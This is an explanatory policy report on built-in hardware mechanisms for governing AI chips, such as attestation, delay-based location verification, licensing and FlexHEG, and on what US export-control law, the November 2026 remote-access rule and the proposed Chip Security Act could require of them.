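# Governing AI chips through built-in hardware mechanisms: which existing institutions could do it, and whether new ones are needed

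## What are hardware-enabled mechanisms, and what work do they leave to institutions?

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features of an AI chip or its firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip) that help to verify or enforce a rule about where the chip is, who uses it or what it does. These chips are the costly processors that companies install by the thousand in data centres to train and run AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 and its newer Blackwell line. Some mechanisms only report information, for example by sending a signed message that confirms the chip's identity or answering a timed signal that shows roughly where it is. Others restrict the chip's use, and might slow it to a fraction of its normal speed unless its owner holds a current licence.

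Most of the interest in hardware-enabled mechanisms comes from export controls. The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls exports of civilian goods with military uses, enforces the rules. They apply to controlled AI chips, which are advanced chips and systems containing them that are classified under 3A090, 4A090 or the related ".z" entries.

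BIS can review the paperwork before a shipment leaves, but it has little information afterwards. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Moving a legally exported chip to a place or user that its authorisation does not allow is called diversion. Nobody has a good measure of how common it is. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites an estimate of 100,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from tens of thousands to a million.

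CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) gave an early full account of the proposal to build part of the enforcement into the chips themselves, which it called "on-chip governance". The report pointed out that similar features were already in use elsewhere. The iPhone blocks unauthorised apps, and Google checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Critics instead cite the Clipper chip, a 1990s device from the US National Security Agency with a back door for government officials.

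### Why governments can regulate AI chips at all

AI chips are physical goods that somebody has to make, sell and ship, whereas data and algorithms cost almost nothing to copy and can cross borders in seconds. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) base their case on this difference and on the small number of companies that matter: Nvidia for design, TSMC in Taiwan for manufacture, and ASML in the Netherlands and a few others for the machines that make chips. Nearly all of these companies are in the United States or allied countries. As of 2023, high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced, so a rule about them would affect very few chips.

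*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists several decent reasons to doubt that this will last. Developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less computing. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, with no single large data centre for a regulator to find. And China is spending heavily on making its own chips.

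The first two of these doubts mainly affect rules about the size of a training run. A rule that a chip must stay in Malaysia works the same whatever the chip computes, and O'Gara and colleagues expect decentralised training to weaken workload monitoring more than location checks or licensing. Chinese chipmaking affects every mechanism, since no American rule puts one into a Huawei chip. Each chip that ships without the necessary features also adds to a stock that is harder to govern, which is why O'Gara and colleagues put special value on mechanisms that owners can add to existing chips.

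### Attestation

Nearly everything else depends on attestation, a chip's cryptographic proof of its identity and of the firmware it runs, made with a secret key stored inside it. The method uses a pair of mathematically linked keys. The private key makes signatures. The public key can check a signature but cannot make one, so the manufacturer can hand it out freely. A typical attestation goes like this:

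1. In the factory, the manufacturer fuses a private key into the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the chip starts up, it loads its firmware only if the firmware carries the manufacturer's own signature. Engineers call this secure boot.
3. A remote server, the verifier, sends the chip a challenge, typically a random number that nobody has used before.
4. The chip takes measurements of its firmware (in effect, short digital fingerprints) and signs them together with the challenge.
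5. The verifier checks the signature with the public key and compares the measurements with those of approved firmware.

If both match, the reply came from that chip and the chip is running approved code. The random number stops anyone from reusing an old reply.

Nvidia already offers customers chip attestation through a free monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence. A small program on the customer's server collects signed measurements from each chip and sends them to Nvidia's attestation service, which compares them with reference values that Nvidia generated when it built the firmware and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand and covers the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Owners of older Hopper chips, such as the H100, can join the service but do not get attestation from it.

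All of this depends on the private key staying secret. An owner who extracted it could load it onto a second chip in a permitted country and use that chip to answer every challenge while the original worked somewhere else. James Petrie, a compute security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia keeps the key on the die itself, where extracting it would take highly specialised tools. A well-funded smuggler might still try. Ansari, citing work from the research institute RAND, notes that Nvidia designed the existing protections for cloud computing, where customers who share a machine need protection from one another, and that they do not defend the chip against physical attack. This matters for export control because the attacker may well be the chip's owner, who has physical access to it and no time limit.

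### Working out where a chip is

The obvious way to locate a chip, satellite positioning, is unreliable. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another think tank, works out the main alternative and notes that researchers have faked GPS signals with about $200 of equipment. The signals also penetrate data centres poorly. Worse, a chip with a GPS receiver reports its own position, and the verifier has to trust that report.

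Delay-based location verification avoids that. A landmark server, which is a trusted machine at a known place, sends the chip a challenge and times its signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server.

Suppose a landmark server stands in Singapore, and an exporter has declared that a certain chip is in Johor, the Malaysian state just across the strait. The landmark sends a challenge and starts its clock. The chip signs the challenge and sends it back, and the clock reads 2 milliseconds (ms). Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum, and the signal had to make the trip twice, so:

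maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 300 km per ms = (2 ÷ 2) × 300 = 300 km

Johor is well inside that circle. If the same chip were in Guangzhou, about 2,600 km from Singapore, the signal would have to travel 5,200 km there and back, which takes a little over 17 ms at the speed of light. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so the trip would take 26 ms by fibre, plus any delay from equipment along the way. A reply from Guangzhou cannot reach Singapore within 2 ms. A smuggler could leave an ordinary computer in Johor to answer in the chip's place, but without the chip's private key, that computer would have to forward the challenge to Guangzhou and wait for the reply. The timing check therefore depends on attestation, and anyone who steals the key can defeat both.

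The 2 ms reply does not show that the chip is in Johor, though, because it could also be in Singapore or a nearby part of Sumatra. This hardly matters for export control, where the question is whether the chip is in China. The southern tip of Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is roughly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply in under about 13 ms rules out both Hainan and the mainland.

Slow replies are hard to interpret because internet traffic takes indirect routes, which makes distance a poor guide to delay. In the ping data that IAPS used, the average round trip from Seoul to Shanghai took about 356 ms, slightly longer than the one from Seoul to Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. When Brass and Aarne applied the strict light-speed calculation to real measurements, the results suggested that compliant chips would often reply too slowly to be cleared, perhaps in more than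 half of cases.

A later unsigned technical note, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, addresses this by proposing that each landmark take around 20 measurements and keep the fastest, and that officials treat a chip as suspicious only after a consistent pattern over hours or days. Combining measurements from several landmarks also helps. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) does this for cloud servers by drawing a circle around each of a set of public measuring points and checking whether the server's supposed location falls inside all of them. Networks give these test signals low priority, which makes the circles larger than necessary and the result less precise, but not wrong.

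A determined cheat has three main options.

- **Slowing the replies down.** This only widens the circle. IAPS suggests a hard time limit as the answer: a reply that arrives too late does not clear the chip, whatever the reason for the delay.
- **Speeding the replies up.** A smuggler can rent dark fibre, meaning spare optical cable that carries no public traffic, for somewhere between $100 and $1,500 per mile per month. It cannot beat light, so it helps only if the time limit is generous. *5G CATS* (2026), which studies location checks over mobile networks, puts the cost of generosity at about 100 km of hidden cable for every millisecond of slack.
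- **Taking over the landmarks.** IAPS cites an experiment in which control of a third of the landmarks moved the estimated location by about 700 km.

How much the slack matters depends on the distance between the places being told apart. Delay-based verification can tolerate ten milliseconds of slack when distinguishing Singapore from China, but even one millisecond is too much when distinguishing Gdansk in Poland from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, about 100 km away. The method therefore looks strong for much of Southeast Asia and weak along some borders, so a single accuracy figure for the whole world would be misleading.

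Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, stress that the method works only once a chip has been installed in a data centre and connected to a network. A chip that is in a shipping container, in a warehouse or switched off sends no reply, and a missing reply could equally result from smuggling, a power cut or a badly configured firewall. The delay also does not show who is using the chip, since the reply still takes 2 ms if a Chinese company rents time on the machine in Johor over the internet.

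### Metering, licensing and FlexHEG

Workload metering means counting how much computing a chip does and signing the count so that outsiders can trust it. The meter could count arithmetic operations, data moved to memory, electricity used or clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor. O'Gara and colleagues report an argument for clock cycles, which is that they are fairly easy to track, harder to tamper with and a good stand-in for the number of operations in a training run. One use would be checking training runs against legal thresholds such as the one in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The H100 already has performance counters that record much of this. Ansari considers them the weakest option against cheating, since Nvidia designed them for debugging and anyone with access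 to the firmware interface can reach them. Even a perfect meter would cover only one chip. A developer could split a training run across several sites and report only some of them, so the reported total is unreliable unless somebody knows which chips exist.

Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it holds a valid, signed licence that its owner must renew. The design has three parts: the licence, a meter that uses it up, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip when the licence runs out. The issuing body signs each licence with its private key, and the chip checks the signature against a public key in memory that nobody can alter. Each licence names one chip, so owners cannot share it, and carries a higher number than the last, so they cannot reuse it. In a RAND version that Ansari describes, an expired licence cuts the chip to 1% of its performance. Intel already uses a similar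 system on some of its processors to let customers pay to unlock features. Licensing is useful for export control because a smuggled chip stops when its current licence runs out, even if it is hidden, unless its new owner can break the meter or the throttle. Without licensing, a smuggled chip that never answers a landmark can run for years.

FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, is the most ambitious of the designs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler processor, the guarantee processor, which can inspect all data entering or leaving the chip. This processor could report on the chip's work or enforce a set of rules. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, the device would wipe its secret keys, and it could also permanently disable the chip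 by blowing tiny fuses. The design is flexible because the rules can be changed, whether by the owner alone, by a group of states voting together, or under some arrangement in between. The processor could also block the chip unless it received a firmware update about every three months. A working FlexHEG could perform the functions of most of the other mechanisms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that adding location checks to one would take less than a year, and that a strong enough version would make them unnecessary. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant is feasible, but concede that early versions may have to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be. Ansari adds that nobody has yet worked out how much routing all of a chip's traffic through a second processor would slow it down.

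### How mature the mechanisms are

These designs are not equally ready to use, though policy papers tend to mention them together as if they were. In April 2026 Ansari sorted 20 of them on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means that production systems or functional prototypes exist. "Near-term" means that the design still needs engineering but no new research. "Requires R&D" covers plausible ideas with no working prototype, and "speculative" covers concepts with no clear way to build them.

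| Mechanism | Ansari's rating, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection, for comparison | Currently deployable |
| Chip registry | Near-term |
| Attestation | Near-term with existing commercial features; requires R&D to withstand a state with the chip in its hands |
| Delay-based location verification | Near-term in software; requires R&D for tamper-resistant hardware |
| Workload metering on the chip | Requires R&D |
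| Offline licensing and remote disablement | Requires R&D; politically speculative where an outside authority can disable chips |
| FlexHEG | Requires R&D |

The rating for location checks already looks a little cautious. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which can estimate a chip's position from communication delays, became generally available in May 2026. By late November it covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. By then Nvidia had also announced that it would require cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to install it. But the system relies on customers' cooperation because they run the software, which has no means of switching a chip off, according to Jacobs's *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*.

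The restrictive designs, which would act on information by themselves, are much further away. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to build properly secured mechanisms into their chips, and Ansari cites a further four years before enough of the new chips are in use. The mechanisms that are ready or nearly ready only produce information, so until then a person or an office has to decide what happens after a failed check.

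### The eight tasks

An early CNAS report said that on-chip mechanisms would need a way to track who owns the chips and some form of inspection to make sure that nobody has tampered with them. That is only part of the work, because even the single check on the chip in Johor involves eight tasks. Someone has to set the rules, certify the designs, hold the keys and approve updates, keep a registry, run the remote checks, inspect sites, enforce the rules and hear appeals.

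| Task | What the Johor check requires | Who would do it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting rules | A duty to answer the landmark, with a schedule and a time limit | BIS, within the powers Congress gives it |
| Certifying designs | Independent evidence that the owner cannot read the key or bypass the firmware | Not settled |
| Holding keys and approving updates | A private key in the chip, and a signed firmware update that adds the location feature | The chip maker, as things stand |
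| Keeping a registry | A record of the chip's identity, its owner and its approved location in Johor | BIS, in Avellar and Grunewald's proposal |
| Running remote checks | A working landmark in Singapore, and someone to start the test | The chip maker runs the landmark; the exporter or end user starts the test when BIS asks |
| Inspecting sites | A visit to the data centre if replies come late or stop | BIS or an accredited auditor |
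| Enforcing | A penalty if the chip turns out to be in Guangzhou | BIS for civil penalties, the Justice Department for crimes |
| Hearing appeals | A way for the owner to show that a broken cable caused the delay | Not settled |

Avellar and Grunewald supply much of the right-hand column. In their division of labour, the chip's owner, who is the party under suspicion, starts the test, and the company that profits from selling more chips times the reply. Letting the owner start the test is less alarming than it sounds, since an owner without the key cannot forge a reply and one who refuses to take part draws attention. The timing is more worrying because the chip's signature proves which chip answered but not how long the answer took. For that, everyone depends on the honesty and competence of whoever operates the landmark.

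Without a registry, officials can tell from a 2 ms reply that some genuine chip is within 300 km of Singapore, but not whether it is the chip the exporter sent to Johor. A registry is also the only practical way to notice that a chip never came online, because officials need to know which chips should reply. IAPS adds that once a registry exists, a smuggler needs chips with approved locations close to where he wants to use them, which is much harder to arrange.

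Ansari argues that chips do not need to be tamper-proof, and that against the strongest attackers it is enough for tampering to leave evidence. That is a more realistic goal for engineers, but it helps only if someone later inspects the chips. Officials already have a tool for this, the end-use check, which is a visit or inquiry to confirm that an exported item is where the exporter declared and is being used as declared. These checks require staff, of whom BIS has few, and the cooperation of the host state, the country where the chip is installed. Accredited auditors, private firms that a regulator would approve to check chips or exporters on its behalf, could take on some of the visits, but the accreditation system does not yet exist.

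*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests FIPS 140-3, the US government's security standard for cryptographic equipment, as a possible template for testing and certifying the guarantee processor.

How much harm a mistake does depends on the mechanism. If a location check only reports, a false alarm leads to some correspondence and perhaps a visit to the owner. The same error does far more harm if the chip can act on the result. *5G CATS* finds that a device which erases its key after a single late reply would disable honest chips even with the time limit set at the 99.9th percentile of normal delays. At a failure rate of one in a thousand, an owner with 10,000 chips, each checked once a day, would lose about ten chips every day. A mistake in offline licensing can do even more harm, because whoever signs the licences can halt an entire data centre by doing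 nothing. The owner would need an answer to an appeal before the current licence ran out.

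## What can United States export control law already require?

Of the eight tasks, setting rules is covered by the most existing law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) gives the executive branch broad power over exports. BIS uses that power to write the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern what companies may ship, where and to whom.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a January rule on chip sales to China, lists the agency's main powers. BIS can regulate exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. It can list controlled items, require licences for them, and take any other action necessary to carry out the Act if no other law forbids it. It can also skip the public consultation that most agencies hold before a rule takes effect.

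### How the rules follow a chip

A chip's classification depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP), a measure of speed. As National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains, the figure comes from the manufacturer's own performance claims:

TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulate operations per second (in trillions) × length of the operation in bits

The 2 counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Nvidia's advertised figure for the H100, 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, already counts both, so the chip's TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. A chip falls under 3A090.a, the main category for data-centre chips, if its TPP is at least 4,800, according to Fenwick's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related to Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules*. A TPP of 1,600 is enough if the chip also has high performance for its area.

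TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan, but American law can still govern a sale from Taiwan to Malaysia under the foreign direct product rule. According to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, the rule covers goods made entirely abroad, with no American parts, if they are the direct product of American technology, software or equipment. BIS enforces the rule. In June 2026 the German company Bosch agreed to pay about $36 million over foreign-made sensors and software it had shipped to Huawei, according to BIS's *News and Updates*.

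Whether a particular shipment needs a licence then depends on the destination, the buyer and the use. Since late 2023 BIS has also considered where the buyer is headquartered, so a shipment to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore needs a licence just as one to its parent in Shanghai would. A licence exception lets an exporter skip the application if it meets fixed conditions. Under one exception for less powerful chips, described in Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024), the exporter had to notify BIS, wait 25 days and hold a written purchase order.

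Export controls still apply to a chip each time it is resold, but the first seller is mostly not liable for what later sellers do with it. Nvidia sells many of its chips through server builders, distributors and a scattered network of small resellers. Avellar and Grunewald explain that neither Nvidia nor the server builder is responsible for what a reseller does unless it had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the chips.

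Under the Export Administration Regulations, "knowledge" of a circumstance includes awareness of a high probability that it exists or will occur. A seller must ask questions when an order raises red flags, such as a configuration that makes no sense for the declared site. The seller also may not avoid learning the answers, for example by telling its sales staff to stop customers from discussing the subject.

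The reseller is also liable, even if it is foreign. BIS can fine it on its own, though an arrest requires an indictment and extradition. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes that BIS can also add a foreign company to the Entity List, its trade blacklist, even if the company has broken no American law. These measures do little to deter a shell company that has no assets and doesn't plan to order again.

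Location checks would make it harder for sellers to claim they did not know. If chips sold through one Malaysian reseller keep failing their checks, the earlier sales stay lawful, because the test is what the seller knew at the time, but the next order from that reseller comes with a red flag. A cautious company might therefore prefer not to collect the data. It is unclear whether leaving an available location feature switched off would count as deliberately avoiding the information.

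### Conditions on a licence

The most direct way to require a built-in mechanism without a new statute is to refuse export licences for chips that lack it. The January 2026 rule is a good precedent because it already attaches technical conditions to chip sales.

Before that rule, BIS presumed it would deny applications to sell Nvidia's H200 to China. It now considers them case by case if the exporter meets certain conditions. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment to confirm the chips' speed, memory bandwidth and other specifications. The laboratory chooses the sample and must have no financial interest in the sale. The buyer must screen its customers to keep unauthorised users from accessing the chips remotely, and the exporter must give BIS a list of remote users with ties to China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.

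If BIS can require a laboratory to measure memory bandwidth before export, it could probably also require the laboratory to confirm that a location feature works. The same licence could require the buyer to keep the feature running. Avellar and Grunewald also treat verification as a condition BIS could place on exports.

BIS can impose such conditions only on sales that need a licence, though, and many do not. A German cloud company with ordinary European customers can generally buy H100s without applying to BIS, and chips sold inside the United States are not exports. BIS can therefore use licence conditions to require a mechanism in the riskiest shipments, but not to make Nvidia put one in every chip.

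### Exemptions for chips with mechanisms

The other route is to exempt chips with suitable mechanisms from the licence requirement. BIS raised this possibility in October 2023, when it asked for technical ideas that might justify exempting some chips from 3A090 and 4A090.

*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a 2024 RAND working paper by Gabriel Kulp and co-authors, examines offline licensing and a design called "fixed set", in which a chip can exchange data at high speed only with a predetermined group of other chips. A buyer could use such chips in small clusters but could not combine thousands of them to train a large model. Chip makers would have a reason to build these chips because they could sell them to customers they would otherwise lose, and BIS would not have to require them to do so.

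BIS's next exemptions depended instead on where the chips were going and how large the order was. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world but exempted many sales. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), most sales to 17 allied countries and Taiwan would need no licence, and neither would small orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per customer per year.

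Large operators could join the Data Center Validated End-User programme, in which BIS approved a company once and then let it build data centres abroad without further licences. In return, a company with worldwide approval had to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries. It also had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries. Members kept inventory logs and reported twice a year. They had already agreed to tell BIS where their chips were, and signed replies from the chips would have been a natural way to verify this. BIS repealed the programme before any such checks began.

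The Trump administration kept its predecessor's idea of using location features. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the Commerce Department and other agencies explore using new and existing location verification features to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern. The recommendation put no duty on chip makers.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS's main concern had meanwhile widened from smuggled chips to include rented ones. A company in Beijing that could not buy H100s could rent time on them in Malaysia. Location checks do not detect such rentals. BIS responded with an interim final rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", which took effect on 19 November 2026 and is open for comment until 19 January 2027.

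Its central provision applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States. According to National Law Review (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that controlled AI chips are going to a data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a United States arms embargo, including China. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips in a group.

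Twelve million TPP is not very much. It takes 758 H100s to pass the threshold, or 334 of the newer B200s, or four full racks of Nvidia's GB300 system. Suppose the data centre in Johor has 2,000 H100s and rents 700 of them to a Beijing company:

700 × 15,832 = 11.1 million TPP

That is below the threshold. If the operator rents the same company another 100 at a site in Thailand, and the two sites share work as a single system, the total rises to about 12.7 million and the control applies.

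The control also covers changes after delivery. If the operator in Johor takes on the Beijing company as a customer a year after buying the chips, BIS treats the new use as a transfer inside Malaysia, and the operator needs authorisation even if it had no part in the original import. Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Systems that only recommend products or content are excluded if someone files a report with BIS.

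A separate provision requires a licence to send controlled AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use. Recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier reports each month on the parties, destination, product, quantity and date. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that exports to the United Arab Emirates now need licences too, except for transactions involving only approved entities.

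The country provision may matter more for hardware mechanisms than the data-centre control. In practice, an ordinary sale to a Malaysian company did not previously need a licence, so BIS had nothing to attach a condition to. Ordinary sales now need one in several of the places where BIS worries most about diversion. BIS could also make a location feature a condition of the American exemption, alongside the monthly reports.

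The rule makes suppliers do much of the investigating. They must obtain information about how a data centre screens its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. BIS guidance from 2025 had already treated it as a red flag if a cloud provider could not say whether its users were headquartered in China. Under the new rule, if a data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, the supplier is presumed to know of a violation unless it resolves the problem before shipping. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises data-centre owners to write audit and termination rights into their contracts and to track how much computing each group of customers receives.

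The rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licensing system, its main exemptions and the Data Center Validated End-User programme. An older, general validated end-user programme remains, as does an exception for companies that develop and manufacture the hardware.

### Facts that the rule depends on

Suppliers can meet these duties with questionnaires, contracts and company records. Some relevant facts are hard to establish that way, and hardware mechanisms could provide only some of them.

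| Fact | What paperwork offers | What a mechanism could add |
|---|---|---|
| The chip is in the declared country | Shipping documents and the buyer's word | Attestation and delay-based location verification, once the chip is online |
| How many controlled chips a site has | Invoices and the operator's inventory | A count of the chips that answer, which leaves out any that are hidden or switched off |
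| Whether two sites work as one | Contracts and network plans | Little at present; a FlexHEG might help, since it can inspect a chip's traffic |
| How much capacity a customer can use | Allocation logs and bills | A partial check on the logs |
| Who owns the customer | Company registers and screening | Nothing |
| Whether the customer is training a model for a Chinese company | Contractual promises | Almost nothing |

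Workload metering is poorly suited to the threshold because it measures how much work the chips have done, while the threshold concerns how much capacity a customer can use at one time. A Beijing company that rents 800 H100s is over the threshold even if it leaves them idle half the time, while one that runs 700 day and night stays under it.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest that auditors examine a cloud provider's allocation logs, billing records and usage data. Attestation could support such an audit by confirming that the 2,000 chips in the logs exist, but it could not show that the operator had listed the Beijing company under the name of a Singaporean front company. The last two rows are the most difficult because the data-centre control depends on who the customer is. The rule even covers a customer outside the embargoed countries that trains models for a Chinese company, and no signal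 from the chip identifies that company.

Hardware mechanisms therefore fit the new country licences much better than the data-centre control. But even for the country licences, they need more detailed records than the rule requires. National Law Review's list of what the monthly reports contain includes the product and quantity but not serial numbers, so officials could not use the reports to tell which chips should be in Johor.

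### Limits of the existing powers

BIS's legal authority to control remote access is uncertain. BIS issued an opinion in 2009 that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed more authority. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law.

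BIS now also says that a 2023 rule already required a licence where a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing. The agency urges companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about past deployments "contestable", which seems fair given what BIS had told the cloud industry for years.

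The weakness affects some parts of the rule more than others. Refusing to license a shipment because of what the buyer plans to do with it is ordinary export control. Treating an operator's decision to accept a new customer as a "transfer", when the chip has neither moved nor changed hands, is harder to justify. Requiring a location feature as a condition of export would have the stronger legal basis, and would probably survive even if a court rejected the controls on rental.

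Another limit is that the foreign direct product rule covers a chip only if American software, technology or equipment was used to design or make it. If a Chinese company designs a chip with Chinese software and makes it on Chinese machines, BIS cannot require a licence or attach conditions to one, though it could still blacklist the companies involved.

The last problem is that the rules change often. BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025 and announced in May that it would not enforce it, but left it formally in place for another 18 months. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, found that the announcement was itself a rule that BIS should have submitted for congressional review (Holland & Knight, 2026). BIS also ended licence-free shipments to foreign-owned chip factories in China in August 2025, eased restrictions on H200 sales to China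 in January 2026 and approved licence-free exports of AI chips to the Emirati government and certain companies that July. All of this except the original Diffusion Rule happened under one administration.

Frequent policy changes undermine exemptions more than licence conditions. BIS can add a condition about existing location software to the next licence it issues, and dropping the condition later does little harm. An exemption for chips with new security hardware has to last long enough for a company to design and sell them. CNAS estimates that development alone could take years, and BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule's exemptions after four months. A chip maker would want more assurance that an exemption will last, and a statute such as the proposed Chip Security Act would at least be harder to withdraw than a BIS rule.

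## What would the Chip Security Act add?

BIS could already make a location feature a condition of an export licence. The Chip Security Act would require BIS to mandate the feature by a deadline, including for sales that need no licence. In March 2026, according to Senator Cotton's office (2026), the bill's two lead sponsors asked the Commerce Secretary to start carrying out some of its provisions without waiting for Congress to pass it, which suggests they think the Commerce Department already has much of the power.

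As of 5 December 2026, the Act is not law. Congressional leaders have agreed to include it in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill, but have not yet released the final text.

### From tracking bill to defence bill

In May 2025, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist, wanted AI chips to contact a secure server whenever they went online, so that the communication delay would show roughly where they were, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. He also wanted to prevent chips from starting without a proper export licence.

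Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the bill on 15 May 2025. U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025) lists Foster among seven original co-sponsors. The bill kept the location check, but on interference with smuggled chips it only told the Commerce Secretary to study the idea. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a July 2025 rewrite, loosened the bill. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga offered to the House's defence bill on 28 June 2026, loosened it again.

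| Provision | May 2025 bill | July 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the main requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What an exported chip needs | To be "outfitted with" a mechanism for location verification | To be "secured by" one | To be secured by a mechanism that can show whether someone has diverted it to a destination of concern |
| Site audits and company statements | Not listed | Listed as acceptable | Listed as acceptable |
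| Reports of suspected diversion | Licence holders must report credible information | The same | The Secretary may require a report when a check fails to clear a chip |
| Stronger mechanisms later | The Secretary must require any found appropriate | The same | The Secretary may require them |
| Interfering with smuggled chips | A subject for study | No duty to require a kill switch | No duty to require a kill switch |

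The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*). In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that senior senators would include it and two other bills on chip exports in a package of changes to the Senate's defence bill. Senate Democrats had just blocked debate on the defence bill over its cost and the Iran war. The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). A month later, three conservative groups were still pressing House leaders to accept the chip measures (Chalfant, 2026, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*), which suggests that the House had not adopted Huizenga's amendment.

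The push gained strength in November, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly resigned after reports about his relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under criminal investigation in the United States over suspected chip smuggling. Megaspeed says it complies with export law. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved the measures on 3 December. He was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed. Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported the next day that the three bills had undergone "minimal changes", according to people familiar with the talks. Both chambers still have to pass the defence package and the president must sign it, though Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

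### What the June 2026 text requires

The June amendment is the best guide to what the final Act may contain. It would require the Commerce Secretary to begin an assessment on the day the law takes effect. If the president signed the Act on 20 December 2026, the Secretary would have to report to Congress within 210 days (by 18 July 2027), publish a proposed rule within 270 days (by 16 September 2027), and issue the final rule within a year (by 20 December 2027).

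The report must list the mechanisms that the Secretary plans to require and give a schedule for introducing them. The assessment it is based on must cover their cost. The report must also include any recommendations for relaxing export controls on chips that carry the mechanisms, which revives the exemption idea that BIS raised in 2023. These recommendations would not be binding, though, so a chip maker could not plan a product around them.

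A Secretary who used all the time allowed would have 95 days to collect comments on the proposed rule, revise it and publish the final version. That is tight for a rule about products in dozens of countries. The main requirement is due on the same day as the final rule, and the text gives companies no separate transition period.

From then on, any covered chip exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country would need a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably verify whether the chip has gone to a destination of concern. Those destinations are the countries under a United States arms embargo, including China, and any others the Secretary adds. The requirement must be consistent with the Secretary's recommendations to Congress, and it can rely only on techniques that were feasible on the day the law took effect. Methods developed after that day would have to wait for a later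 round of rules.

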